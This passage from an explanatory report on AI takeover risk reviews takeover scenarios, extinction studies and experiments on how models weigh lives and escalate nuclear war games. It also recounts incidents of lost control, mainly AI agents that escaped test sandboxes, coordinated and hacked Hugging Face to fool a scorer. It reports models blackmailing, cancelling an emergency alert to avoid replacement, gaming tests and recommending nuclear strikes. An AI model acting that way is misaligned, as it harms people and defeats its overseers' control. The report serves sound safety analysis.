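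Yudkowsky and Soares chose their set-up partly because it was "plausible and easy to write", according to the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say they made Galvanic fairly careful so that Sable would face a challenge. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they add that readers would have found a faster story less plausible, and that they wanted to show how many options an escaped AI would have. *Book Review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that the book presents the story only as an example. The story's ending illustrates Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about indifferent AIs, so it can't also be evidence for that argument.

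### Where are the people who fight back?

AI 2027 describes the AIs' plans in much more detail than human resistance. In October 2027, news of Agent-4's misalignment causes a huge backlash. Congress issues subpoenas, and European leaders, joined by India, Israel, Russia and China, hold summits demanding a pause. After the committee votes to continue, this opposition achieves almost nothing. By 2028, the people who warned about AI are mocked. When the factories spread into inhabited areas in 2030, money and a captured media are enough to get permission.

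Some of this is believable, since cures and generous incomes would win many people over. But governments that fear for their survival could do more than protest. In the competing-AIs scenario, foreign governments threaten to bomb American data centres, and one attacks. The same research group has therefore portrayed the rest of the world as nearly helpless in one scenario and dangerous enough to force the United States to negotiate in another. The assumption about how other countries react probably matters as much as any assumption about the AIs' motives.

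Readers of the competing-AIs scenario complained that its humans respond too well. One doubted that four deaths in hospital would alarm the public for long, because far deadlier events soon drop out of the news. The author agreed that people might not care until it was too late. Another reader thought countries would fight over chip factories. The author considered an attack on Taiwan plausible, but guessed that countries would find cyberattacks more attractive than bombing, and that cyberattacks would slow AI progress by only about 10 per cent.

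Vitalik Buterin mainly objects that only one side in the race ending gets the benefits of superhuman AI. He calls the biological attack "far from the slam-dunk" that the story describes. Kokotajlo answers that in this ending, humanity never works out how to make AIs loyal to people, so it has no superhuman defender. This is a fair defence of the story's logic, but it makes the result depend heavily on that one assumption. In the competing-AIs scenario, where people do have a loyal AI, nearly all of them live.

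Yudkowsky and Soares rule out such a defender by making no other AI as capable as Sable, partly because they consider this realistic. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, they suggest screening at laboratories and stronger internet security, but say that even a massive effort probably wouldn't help much against an AI smarter than humans. That may be right about Sable at the end of the story, but it is less convincing about the period when Sable is still hiding and needs human workers, because early discovery could ruin its plan.

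### What games could add

Tabletop exercises could reduce the author's control over the ending, because different people play the governments, companies and AIs. The person who decides what an AI wants doesn't also decide whether a president believes it. The AI 2027 team ran such exercises while writing and says this forced them to be much more concrete about strategy.

AI 2027 doesn't report how the players in the AI's role treated human factions, so its exercises can't settle whether AIs would seek allies or betray them. A useful record would give the number of games and what the AI players did in each, including whether they kept their promises and whether they killed people before or after winning. Even then, the results would show only what people playing under someone else's rules think an AI would do.

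## Studies of whether everyone could be killed

Killing everyone on Earth would be extraordinarily hard, though AI 2027 describes the killing in only a few sentences. Researchers can study how hard it would be without knowing an AI's motives, and their work suggests that a disaster could kill billions of people and still leave humanity far from extinction.

### RAND's search for a way

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who led the study, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill every last person,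 not whether it would try. The collapse of civilisation didn't count as extinction if anyone survived.

The team looked at nuclear war, disease and deliberate climate change. They thought nuclear war would most likely not kill everyone, even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. People are too numerous and too spread out for the explosions to reach them all. The fires would put less ash into the air than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs did, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

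The team was less sure about disease. Vermeer calls a pandemic a plausible extinction threat. The report itself is more guarded, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the team as unable to determine whether a pandemic was likely to cause extinction but also unable to rule it out. The main obstacle they saw was that some communities would cut themselves off, and an AI would have to reach them separately.

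Ordinary global warming wouldn't kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and the RAND team found that deliberately releasing them on a huge scale could leave nowhere on Earth for people to live. The team described this as a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of its own hypothesis, although it wasn't sure what an AI would contribute. RAND's study is therefore less reassuring than its reputation suggests, because one of the three methods would work if somebody managed to carry it out, and the team couldn't rule out another.

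Vermeer's team concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it had that goal, controlled the physical systems needed to achieve it, deceived or persuaded people for long enough, and could keep running after the people who maintained it were dead. The last requirement is close to what Cotra calls self-sufficiency. The Sociable reports that, in RAND's view, the infrastructure AI depends on today would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died.

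Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps without intending to. He still opposes halting AI development, because people care a great deal about its benefits. He would rather reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the most potent greenhouse gases, watch more closely for pandemics and pay for AI safety research.

### How many people a nuclear war would kill

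A nuclear war could kill far more people through hunger than through explosions. Smoke from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere and block sunlight for years, so harvests would fail even in countries that were not bombed. Researchers still disagree about how bad this would be. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a peer-reviewed review, reports one team's 2022 estimate that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after a war between the United States and Russia. Another team had predicted in 2019 that the effects would be milder because less soot would form and it would spread less widely.

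The table shows four of the wars behind the higher estimate. The first three are between India and Pakistan, and the last involves attacks on the United States, Russia, China and several American allies. Each share is a fraction of the 6.7 billion people in the countries covered, based on 2010 data.

| Soot in the upper atmosphere | Weapons used on cities | Killed by the explosions | Without food by the end of the second year | Share without food |
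|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 100 | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 27 million tonnes | 250 | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 21% |
| 47 million tonnes | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| 150 million tonnes | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

Greenblatt's guess that such a war would kill less than a quarter of humanity fits the first two rows but not the last two. It could hold after an all-out war only if there were much less soot than in the 2022 estimate, or if people coped much better.

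The estimate makes pessimistic assumptions about how people would cope. It assumes that countries stop trading food and that stored food runs out by the end of the first year. Each country then gives as many people as possible just enough to live on, and everyone else gets nothing. Farmers don't switch to hardier crops, and nobody produces food in ways that need little sunlight. If countries instead shared all their food equally, and people ate the grain now fed to animals and wasted no food at home, there would be enough for everyone even after the war in the third row, which leaves 2.5 billion people without food under the estimate's assumptions.

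Sharing food better couldn't save everyone after the largest war, because the world would have less than a third of its normal food calories in the second year. The estimate also leaves out factors that would make matters worse, such as fuel and fertiliser shortages. Unless the 2019 team is right about the soot, Greenblatt's guess looks too low for a war of this size.

An AI could also change how well people coped. One that still needed human workers would have a reason to keep food moving between countries, but one trying to weaken its opponents could interfere with shipping or persuade governments to hoard food.

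Even in the last row, at least a billion people would survive the second year, including some in Australia and New Zealand, where harvests would suffer least. ÓhÉigeartaigh agrees with RAND that a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, but adds that it would leave the survivors much less able to deal with anything else that went wrong. A takeover in which an AI tricked two governments into a nuclear war could therefore kill a billion people or more without killing everyone.

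### The last few per cent

A forecasting tournament on threats to humanity defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. A disaster that killed four in five people would leave 1.6 billion of today's 8 billion alive. To reduce that number to 5,000, something would then have to kill all but one in every 320,000 survivors. According to *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?*, an article on AISafety.info, one participant thought the difficulty of killing so many of the remaining people was perhaps the most common argument the forecasters made against extinction by AI.

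Each successive blow would also tend to be less effective, because the survivors would be the people hardest to reach. They might live on remote islands or in the far north, or have reached a shelter in time. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to reach virtually everyone across all the environments people live in, and people would also have to fail to learn about the threat and respond to it. He knows of no credible work describing how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1 and 5 per cent of the world's population. Some researchers think people would survive even an asteroid impact like the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs.

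Stored food lasts a small population much longer than a large one. Supplies that would feed everyone on Earth for a month would feed 1 per cent of them for more than eight years, if they could reach the stores and the food didn't spoil. The climate would stay disturbed for about a decade after a large nuclear war, so the food would last for most of that time. A shelter that couldn't protect a country's population could still protect enough people to prevent extinction.

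Vermeer calculates that a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But if the 800,000 were scattered at random, a village of 500 would have only about a 5 per cent chance of containing even one, and many survivors might never meet another. A community that had cut itself off before the disease arrived would have much better prospects, because its members could still farm and raise children together. This is why RAND's team emphasised isolated groups.

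RAND's report also warns that a small surviving population might die out even if it were large enough to recover, because it would be far more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. It adds that a capable enemy might combine several methods, so that no single one had to kill everybody. ÓhÉigeartaigh similarly thinks disease is most likely to cause extinction in combination with something else.

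All this requires continued effort, and an AI may have little reason to make it. If it was killing people because they might stop it, it would gain little by killing the people of an Arctic fishing village with no computers. The last survivors would therefore be the hardest and least useful people to kill. An AI that wanted power might stop long before it reached them, unless it thought they might rebuild.

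### An AI that has already won

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that studies threats to human survival, replied to RAND in June 2025 with *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. Its main objection is that an AI wouldn't have to kill everyone to take over. It could take control first and then kill people by any method, over any length of time. The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed 1,150 people in a country of 9 million, or about one in 8,000, and led the Netherlands to surrender.

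The Netherlands is a better example than it appears in the Observatory's reply. During the occupation that followed, the Germans murdered about 100,000 Dutch Jews, roughly three-quarters of the country's Jewish population and nearly ninety times as many people as had died in Rotterdam. German control of the country made these murders far easier. It also gave the occupiers the power to kill almost anyone else, but most of the Dutch population survived because the Germans had no wish to kill them.

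Control would also remove most of the obstacles that RAND identified. An AI that already ruled the world would have the physical systems it needed and would no longer have to hide what it was doing. If robots could also maintain its machines, the only condition left on RAND's list would be that the AI wanted to cause extinction. It could then take decades to kill the survivors. If 800,000 people were in hiding and the AI found and killed a tenth of those still alive each year, fewer than 5,000 would be left after 49 years, ignoring births. The AI could also prevent births and wait for the survivors to die.

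The Observatory also criticised RAND for looking at only three methods, when something much cleverer than a human might think of others. One commenter replied that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and that the Observatory should name a strategy RAND had missed. The commenter also accused the Observatory of moving the goalposts, since RAND had deliberately limited its study to ways of killing everyone and hadn't tried to reassure people about nuclear war. This is a reasonable defence of the study but not of Vermeer's broader hypothesis, which was about any tools an AI might have, including methods that nobody can test because nobody has thought of them.

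The RAND report considered more than a single attack. It discussed combined attacks and the need to pursue survivors, and one of its four requirements was that the AI be able to keep going without human help. It mostly left out the case of an AI that had finished fighting and could take as long as it liked.

RAND's requirement that an AI want extinction is the most doubtful of the four. Vermeer writes that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident, which seems right for the three they studied. But an AI that ruled the world could make the Earth uninhabitable through industrial expansion without caring whether anyone died. *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?* argues that this would reach even the remote groups who could outlast a war or a pandemic, because it would change the whole planet. The article also says that people might survive if the AI cared about them a little or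 had made some kind of deal, so the answer still depends on the AI's motives, which no study of weapons can settle.

### Half of humanity

These studies answer different parts of the question. RAND's applies mainly to an AI that tries to exterminate people while they can still resist, using means people already understand. The famine estimates describe what might follow one particular war, whoever started it. The Observatory and AISafety.info discuss what an AI could do after winning, and they offer arguments rather than measurements. Together, the studies make it harder to believe that an AI could kill everyone by accident during a struggle for power, or with a single attack, but they give much less reason to doubt that a takeover could kill half of humanity.

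RAND's standard is extinction, so a disaster that killed 99 per cent of people would count as a failure for the AI. Most of what protects the last survivors does little for everyone else. Isolation, for example, can't save the more than half of humanity who live in towns and cities.

An AI could also cause death on this scale without most of the abilities on RAND's list. It wouldn't have to want extinction or hunt down survivors. It might not have to run the world's machines by itself, because the 4 billion survivors might include enough of the workers it needed. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* says that RAND's report treats an AI deceiving the people who control nuclear weapons as a serious risk. If the deception succeeded and the higher famine estimate is right, that alone could kill more than half of humanity.

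## Experiments on how AI models weigh human lives and behave in conflict

Researchers can't examine the motives of AIs that don't exist yet, but they can test today's language models, which learn from human writing before developers train them to be helpful and avoid harm. These tests bear on the hopes that AIs will care at least slightly about people and that they will hold back in a conflict. All the tests use questions, games or invented situations.

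### How models trade lives

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes and made them choose "A" or "B". One outcome might be that the model receives a pet parrot, and another that AIs gain the legal right to own property. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would look undecided.

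They then gave each outcome a value μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers, and looked for the numbers that best fitted the model's choices. The probability that the model prefers x to y is

P = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the gap between the values into a probability. If x is worth 1, y is worth 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. A model's preferences are coherent if one set of values predicts most of its choices. Larger models were more coherent. The largest almost never went round in a circle, preferring x to y, y to z and z to x.

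To compare lives, the researchers varied the number of people, N, and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Suppose a is 1 for both the United States and Japan, and b is 2.3 higher for Japan. Ten American lives are then worth the same as one Japanese life, because ln 10 is about 2.3. This is roughly the exchange rate Mazeika and colleagues found for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers note that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people if asked outright.

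The shape of the curve may matter more for survival than the ranking of countries. On a logarithmic curve, going from one life to ten adds as much value as going from a million to ten million. If the same curve applied to all of humanity, 8 billion people would be worth 22.8 units more than one person, and losing half of them would remove only 0.7 units, or 3 per cent of that difference. An AI with these preferences would care a good deal about avoiding extinction but very little about whether half of humanity died. This extrapolation is speculative, but it shows that an AI could value human lives and still let billions of people die.

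### Preferences that don't motivate

Answers to hypothetical questions might have little to do with what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the measurement on seven newer models and again found coherent preferences, including over saving people of different nationalities and religions. The fitted values predicted 94 per cent of the choices held back for checking.

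Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether a model would work harder for an outcome it preferred. They told the model it was competing, for example to write an essay or translate a Chinese text, and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. Some of the outcomes offered came from the top third of the model's own ranking and others from the bottom third. Other AI models judged which entry was better without knowing what the sponsor had offered.

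Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, since entries written after an explicit plea for more effort won 77 per cent of the time. When winning would fund something harmful, their entries won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with entries that had no sponsor. Developers had probably trained the models to avoid the harmful causes that Zhou and Ackerman chose. That training probably affected the models' work, while the preferences measured by forced choices did not.

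This is a serious problem for anyone who treats GPT-4o's exchange rates as goals. It weakens the hope that AIs would spare people less, because whether an AI that ruled the world spared people would depend on which outcome it chose, not on how hard it worked at a task such as writing an essay. Choosing between a habitable Earth and a faster start on its factories, for example, is closer to the questions Mazeika and colleagues asked. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' donation advice matched their preferences. Preferences might therefore guide a model's choices without making it try harder. But sparing people would require an AI to give something up, which neither the forced choices nor the competition required of a model.

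### Blackmail and a cancelled emergency call

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments on models from several developers. Each model worked as an agent inside a fictional company, where it could read emails and act without asking permission. When the models learned that someone planned to replace them, some resorted to blackmail.

In the most extreme scenario, the executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen. The model could cancel the automatic alert that would have brought help, and most of the models were willing to cancel it and let the executive die. Anthropic said this set-up was extremely contrived. Its scenarios put the crucial facts close together and left the models few options besides failing at their goal and harming someone.

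The experiment is better evidence of whether a model would kill to keep power than of whether it cares slightly about people. From the model's point of view, saving the executive meant being replaced and giving up any chance to pursue its goal. A model unwilling to give up that much could still be willing to give up a billionth of its resources to keep people alive.

Newer models do much better, at least on blackmail. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people in up to 96 per cent of runs, but no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in the same evaluation. According to heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*, Anthropic blamed the original behaviour on "internet text portraying AI as evil and self-preserving". If that is right, models can learn from human writing to threaten people as well as to be kind to them.

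Further training apparently removed this behaviour, but it isn't clear how far the improvement extends. A newer model with a perfect score on the blackmail test might still block the emergency call. The Jerusalem Post reports that Anthropic still treats the problem as active. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four more kinds of failure in frontier models working as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

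### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In 2024, war-game studies by Rivera and colleagues and by Lamparth and colleagues found that language models tended to escalate. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports on longer games with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, totaling 329 turns, in pairs as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted what the other would do, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

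At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. There were only three all-out nuclear attacks. Gemini launched one deliberately. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, but a rule that simulated accidents turned it into an all-out attack.

The models never chose any of the eight concessions available to them, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting position, in about 7 per cent of their choices. Threats didn't work well, as one side de-escalated only a quarter of the time after the other took a nuclear-level action.

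GPT-5.2 was far more aggressive in games with a deadline. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 per cent. This resembles the weak AI that attacks because it would certainly lose if it waited. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios, and that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding.

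The rules also pushed the models towards escalation. Whichever side took the more extreme action gained territory, and a side that gained enough won outright. One side's gain was always the other's loss, so the game had no equivalent of the settlements in Fearon's model that leave both sides better off than war. The prompts described one leader as having a high tolerance for risk, and told some players that their opportunity might not come again. So the finding that models never concede is much weaker evidence about real negotiations than it sounds. The game does show that these models didn't treat the first use of a nuclear weapon as unthinkable, even though governments have avoided it since 1945.

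### A much larger test with a calmer result

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found far more restraint. They asked eight models what a state should do in 151 scenarios written by experts, and collected about 380,000 answers. In half of the scenarios, the state faced a crisis or war and could do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers to these scenarios, but recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

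Part of the gap between the two studies comes from repetition. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players together made about 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, nuclear weapons would be used in 47 per cent of games. A model that looks very restrained in a single answer could still be dangerous in a long crisis. But 47 per cent is only half of what Payne observed, so his rules and scenarios probably account for much of the rest.

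The models Jensen and colleagues tested were also inconsistent, giving the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, but in only 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this may reflect real differences in strategy, and they had no human answers for comparison.

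One small check suggests that models will look for a compromise if the format allows it. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions about arms control, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed some form of conditional cooperation. Payne's list of actions included surrender and concessions, but no bargain in which each side gave something up.

### Sparing an enemy who can't fight back

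*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) is the closest thing to a test of whether AI models care slightly about people. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a game against an opponent with no nuclear weapons. A nuclear strike would always win, and the opponent couldn't retaliate. According to the prompt, the leaders expected to win. There was no mention of civilians or morality in the prompt.

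In one version, the country would lose unless it launched. In another, the sides were level. In the third, the country was so far ahead that it would win without launching, so sparing the opponent meant giving up almost nothing. The table shows how often each model recommended a launch when the prompt was in English, with 30 runs for each version.

| Model | Losing | Level | Already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
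| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93% | 88% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Max | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 83% | 100% |

Claude Opus 4.6 behaved roughly as an AI that cared slightly about human lives might. It never launched when it had a chance of winning without launching, but it nearly always launched when that was the only way to win. A takeover by an AI like that could kill many people during the fighting and then spare the survivors. Four of the other models launched every time, even when they had already won, as one would expect from a model that was completely indifferent to human lives or one that treated the scenario as a board game.

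The board-game explanation is plausible because Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game. Several models had refused to answer when Touchent asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. A model that kills imaginary people in a game may behave quite differently when it believes the people are real, as a person might.

The results also varied with language. When Touchent translated the prompt into Japanese, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never launched in the version where it was already winning. In a separate experiment, Touchent kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in. It launched 93 per cent of the time when reasoning in English and 37 per cent when reasoning in Japanese. Sonnet often raised moral objections that appeared nowhere in the prompt. In the main English runs of the already-winning version, it launched in one of the 13 runs where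 it used moral language, compared with 11 of the other 17. Touchent can't tell whether the moral reasoning caused the restraint.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three conflict studies. It recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' study, used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of its games in Payne's and launched in every English run in Touchent's. The studies measured different things, but the results vary too widely for any single number to describe how restrained the model is. Results also depend on the model, since Opus and GPT-5.2 gave opposite answers to the same prompt. For now, a claim that language models are peaceful or warlike is of little use without a description of the set-up that produced it.

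### What today's models can tell us about later AIs

Optimists hope that AIs will learn some concern for people from human writing. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano expects AI preferences to form messily, which leaves many ways for an AI to end up caring a little about the civilisation that made it. He knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI won't care at all. He could accept an estimate as low as 50 per cent for the chance that an AI cares a little, but not 10 per cent.

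The experiments give this view some support. Opus gave up a guaranteed win to avoid a massacre, and Sonnet raised the moral cost of a strike unprompted. Among the models Mazeika and colleagues studied, larger ones were also more averse to gaining power through physical force. But developers had trained these models to avoid harm, so the results can't show how much of the restraint came from human writing alone. In a misaligned AI, at least some of that training would have failed.

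Soares's claim is about an extremely capable AI that has thought through what it wants, so decent behaviour by a much weaker model is only indirect evidence against him. A simpler objection is that a model trained on human writing learns to predict what a caring person would say, and can do so without caring. That wouldn't matter to the people whose lives are at stake if the AI reliably acted as a caring person would. But present models aren't reliable, since their restraint can depend on the language they reason in.

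A commenter under Soares's post made a different argument. A weak AI that cares about "something about humans" may keep people alive and well, but a very capable AI might find a way to get what it values without keeping them alive. For example, an AI that values expressions of human gratitude would no longer need people once it could build machines that produced better expressions of gratitude. This argument is harder to test because no existing model has enough power over the world to show whether this would happen.

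*Utility Engineering* also found that larger models were more opposed to having their values changed. This opposition could help preserve an AI's care for people if it already has it, but it could also make it harder for developers to correct an AI that cares about a poor imitation of people.

The best evidence for Christiano's side would be experiments in which models gave up something they were working for in order to protect people, even though the prompt didn't mention ethics. The behaviour would have to hold across languages and survive heavy training towards unrelated goals. Researchers could also vary how much a model has to lose. If an agent managing $1,000 gives up $1 to protect people and an agent managing $1 billion gives up $1 million, that would suggest a preference for spending a fixed share of resources on protecting people, which would lead even a very rich AI to spare them.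 If both give up $1, their concern for people would probably be too weak to matter once an AI controlled galaxies.

It would support Soares's side if more capable models had a stronger preference for substitutes over people. Researchers could test this by offering models a choice between keeping real people alive and running simulated ones who report greater happiness. They could also train a model to pursue some other goal very effectively and see whether it lost its concern for people, even if it still talked kindly.

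Reassuring results will become harder to trust as models get better at recognising tests, because a misaligned AI that wanted to take over would have a strong reason to seem kind until it had succeeded. Bad results would be easier to believe, since such an AI would gain nothing by pretending to be cruel.

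## Incidents in which developers lost control of AI systems and regained it

Developers have already lost control of AI systems outside planned experiments on the systems' motives. The systems took unauthorised actions, sometimes for days, before people stopped them. These accidents are the most direct evidence that people could lose control of AI without immediately losing everything, though the strength of that evidence depends on what counts as losing control.

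### Degrees of lost control

Definitions of "loss of control" differ mostly over how hard it must be to regain control. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition, quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible".

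*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, grades cases by severity and duration. Apollo's researchers chose this approach because they found no clear, shared definition of loss of control in writing about AI or in other safety-critical industries. Even a small, brief loss of control counts, whereas the 2026 definition would exclude it if a company could end it by switching off some servers. This makes Apollo's approach more useful for learning from near misses and the 2026 definition more useful for planning for catastrophes.

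Other definitions are broader. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers any risk from people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that a chatbot getting round one of its restrictions technically counts as a loss of control, so a bare count of incidents means little.

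The table puts three cases on one scale.

| | How long it lasts | What recovery takes | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained incident | Hours to weeks | Switching off the systems, changing passwords, rebuilding some servers | Almost nobody notices |
| Lasting rogue system | Months or years | Finding copies in many countries, perhaps closing networks that people rely on | Anything from a nuisance to a war |
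| Permanent disempowerment | For ever | Nothing works | They live without any say in the future, or they die |

As far as anyone knows, developers have regained control in every incident so far. Even a short loss of control could do great harm, for example if an AI released a deadly virus an hour before its operators switched it off. A permanent loss of control might kill nobody. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* notes that irreversible scenarios don't always end in extinction, and that they range from dystopias to the complete marginalisation of humanity. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), enough disruption would also cause people to lose control, even if no AI gained it. Faulty AIs might, for example, bring down power grids and payment systems, leaving nobody in charge.

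### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of how well they could hack. OpenAI had turned off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full abilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone in an isolated environment without internet access.

The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra both work at METR. The three spent six days at OpenAI, which didn't pay them but could remove non-public information from what they published.

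Tens of thousands of agents started the test. About 1,200 of them found a way to message one another, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 took part in the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, and the rest ran on the public model GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents were trying to pass the test, but many of them had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. The agents soon worked out how to get the right answers by cheating. But they believed that OpenAI's scoring software would also check how they had found the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly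 to learn enough about the software to fool it. In fact, the software checked only the answers, so the attack did not help them.

### Who noticed, and when

| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left messages for one another during training, then reached the internet | An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May |
| 26 June–5 July | Took control of an internal OpenAI service, which then crashed | Staff investigated an alert on 27 June and let the test continue, then took the service offline on 5 July |
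| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and locked them out |
| 13–19 July | Gained full control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July |
| 20–29 July | Lost their access | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack and shut the models down |

Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did. Its AI-based monitoring software flagged the intrusion, and staff locked the agents out on 13 July, two days after the break-in. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it still didn't know whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

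OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, 12 days after its agents got back onto the internet. It did so only because agents had also attacked its own network and set off an alarm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts in its technical report that some of these signs could have led to a faster response. The people who handled the crash in early July hadn't realised that agents were communicating with one another, even though a different team had seen this in May.

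The attack ended partly by luck. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at once. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected external process probably killed them. OpenAI didn't yet know about the attack, so this can't have been its response. By the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents, they were already much less active. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, blocked them completely the next day, and reported on 23 July that it had shut down everything using that family of models. Six days later, it found another version still running.

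The harm was small for an attack of this size. The agents ran commands on dozens of servers and copied four private collections of code, and Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace passwords. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently connected with the test.

Schneier, a security expert, thinks the incident would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. Hugging Face did not know for several days who had built its attacker. If rogue agents broke into a military network during a tense period, a government might blame a rival state and retaliate before anyone found the real cause.

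### More incidents than the public knew about

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack and other incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. The complaint mentions Australian government websites and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. No court has tested the allegations, and many of the 80 incidents may have been minor. Other developers have had similar problems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results.

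One of California's allegations suggests that OpenAI got much better at noticing escapes but remained slow to stop them. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent escaped during training and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing halted the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours until human reviewers stepped in.

Two hours might be too long with a more dangerous system. In July, the agents took less than 13 hours to go from a foothold in one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator-level access across several. OpenAI didn't learn about it for more than a week.

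### Why the absence of a takeover is weak evidence

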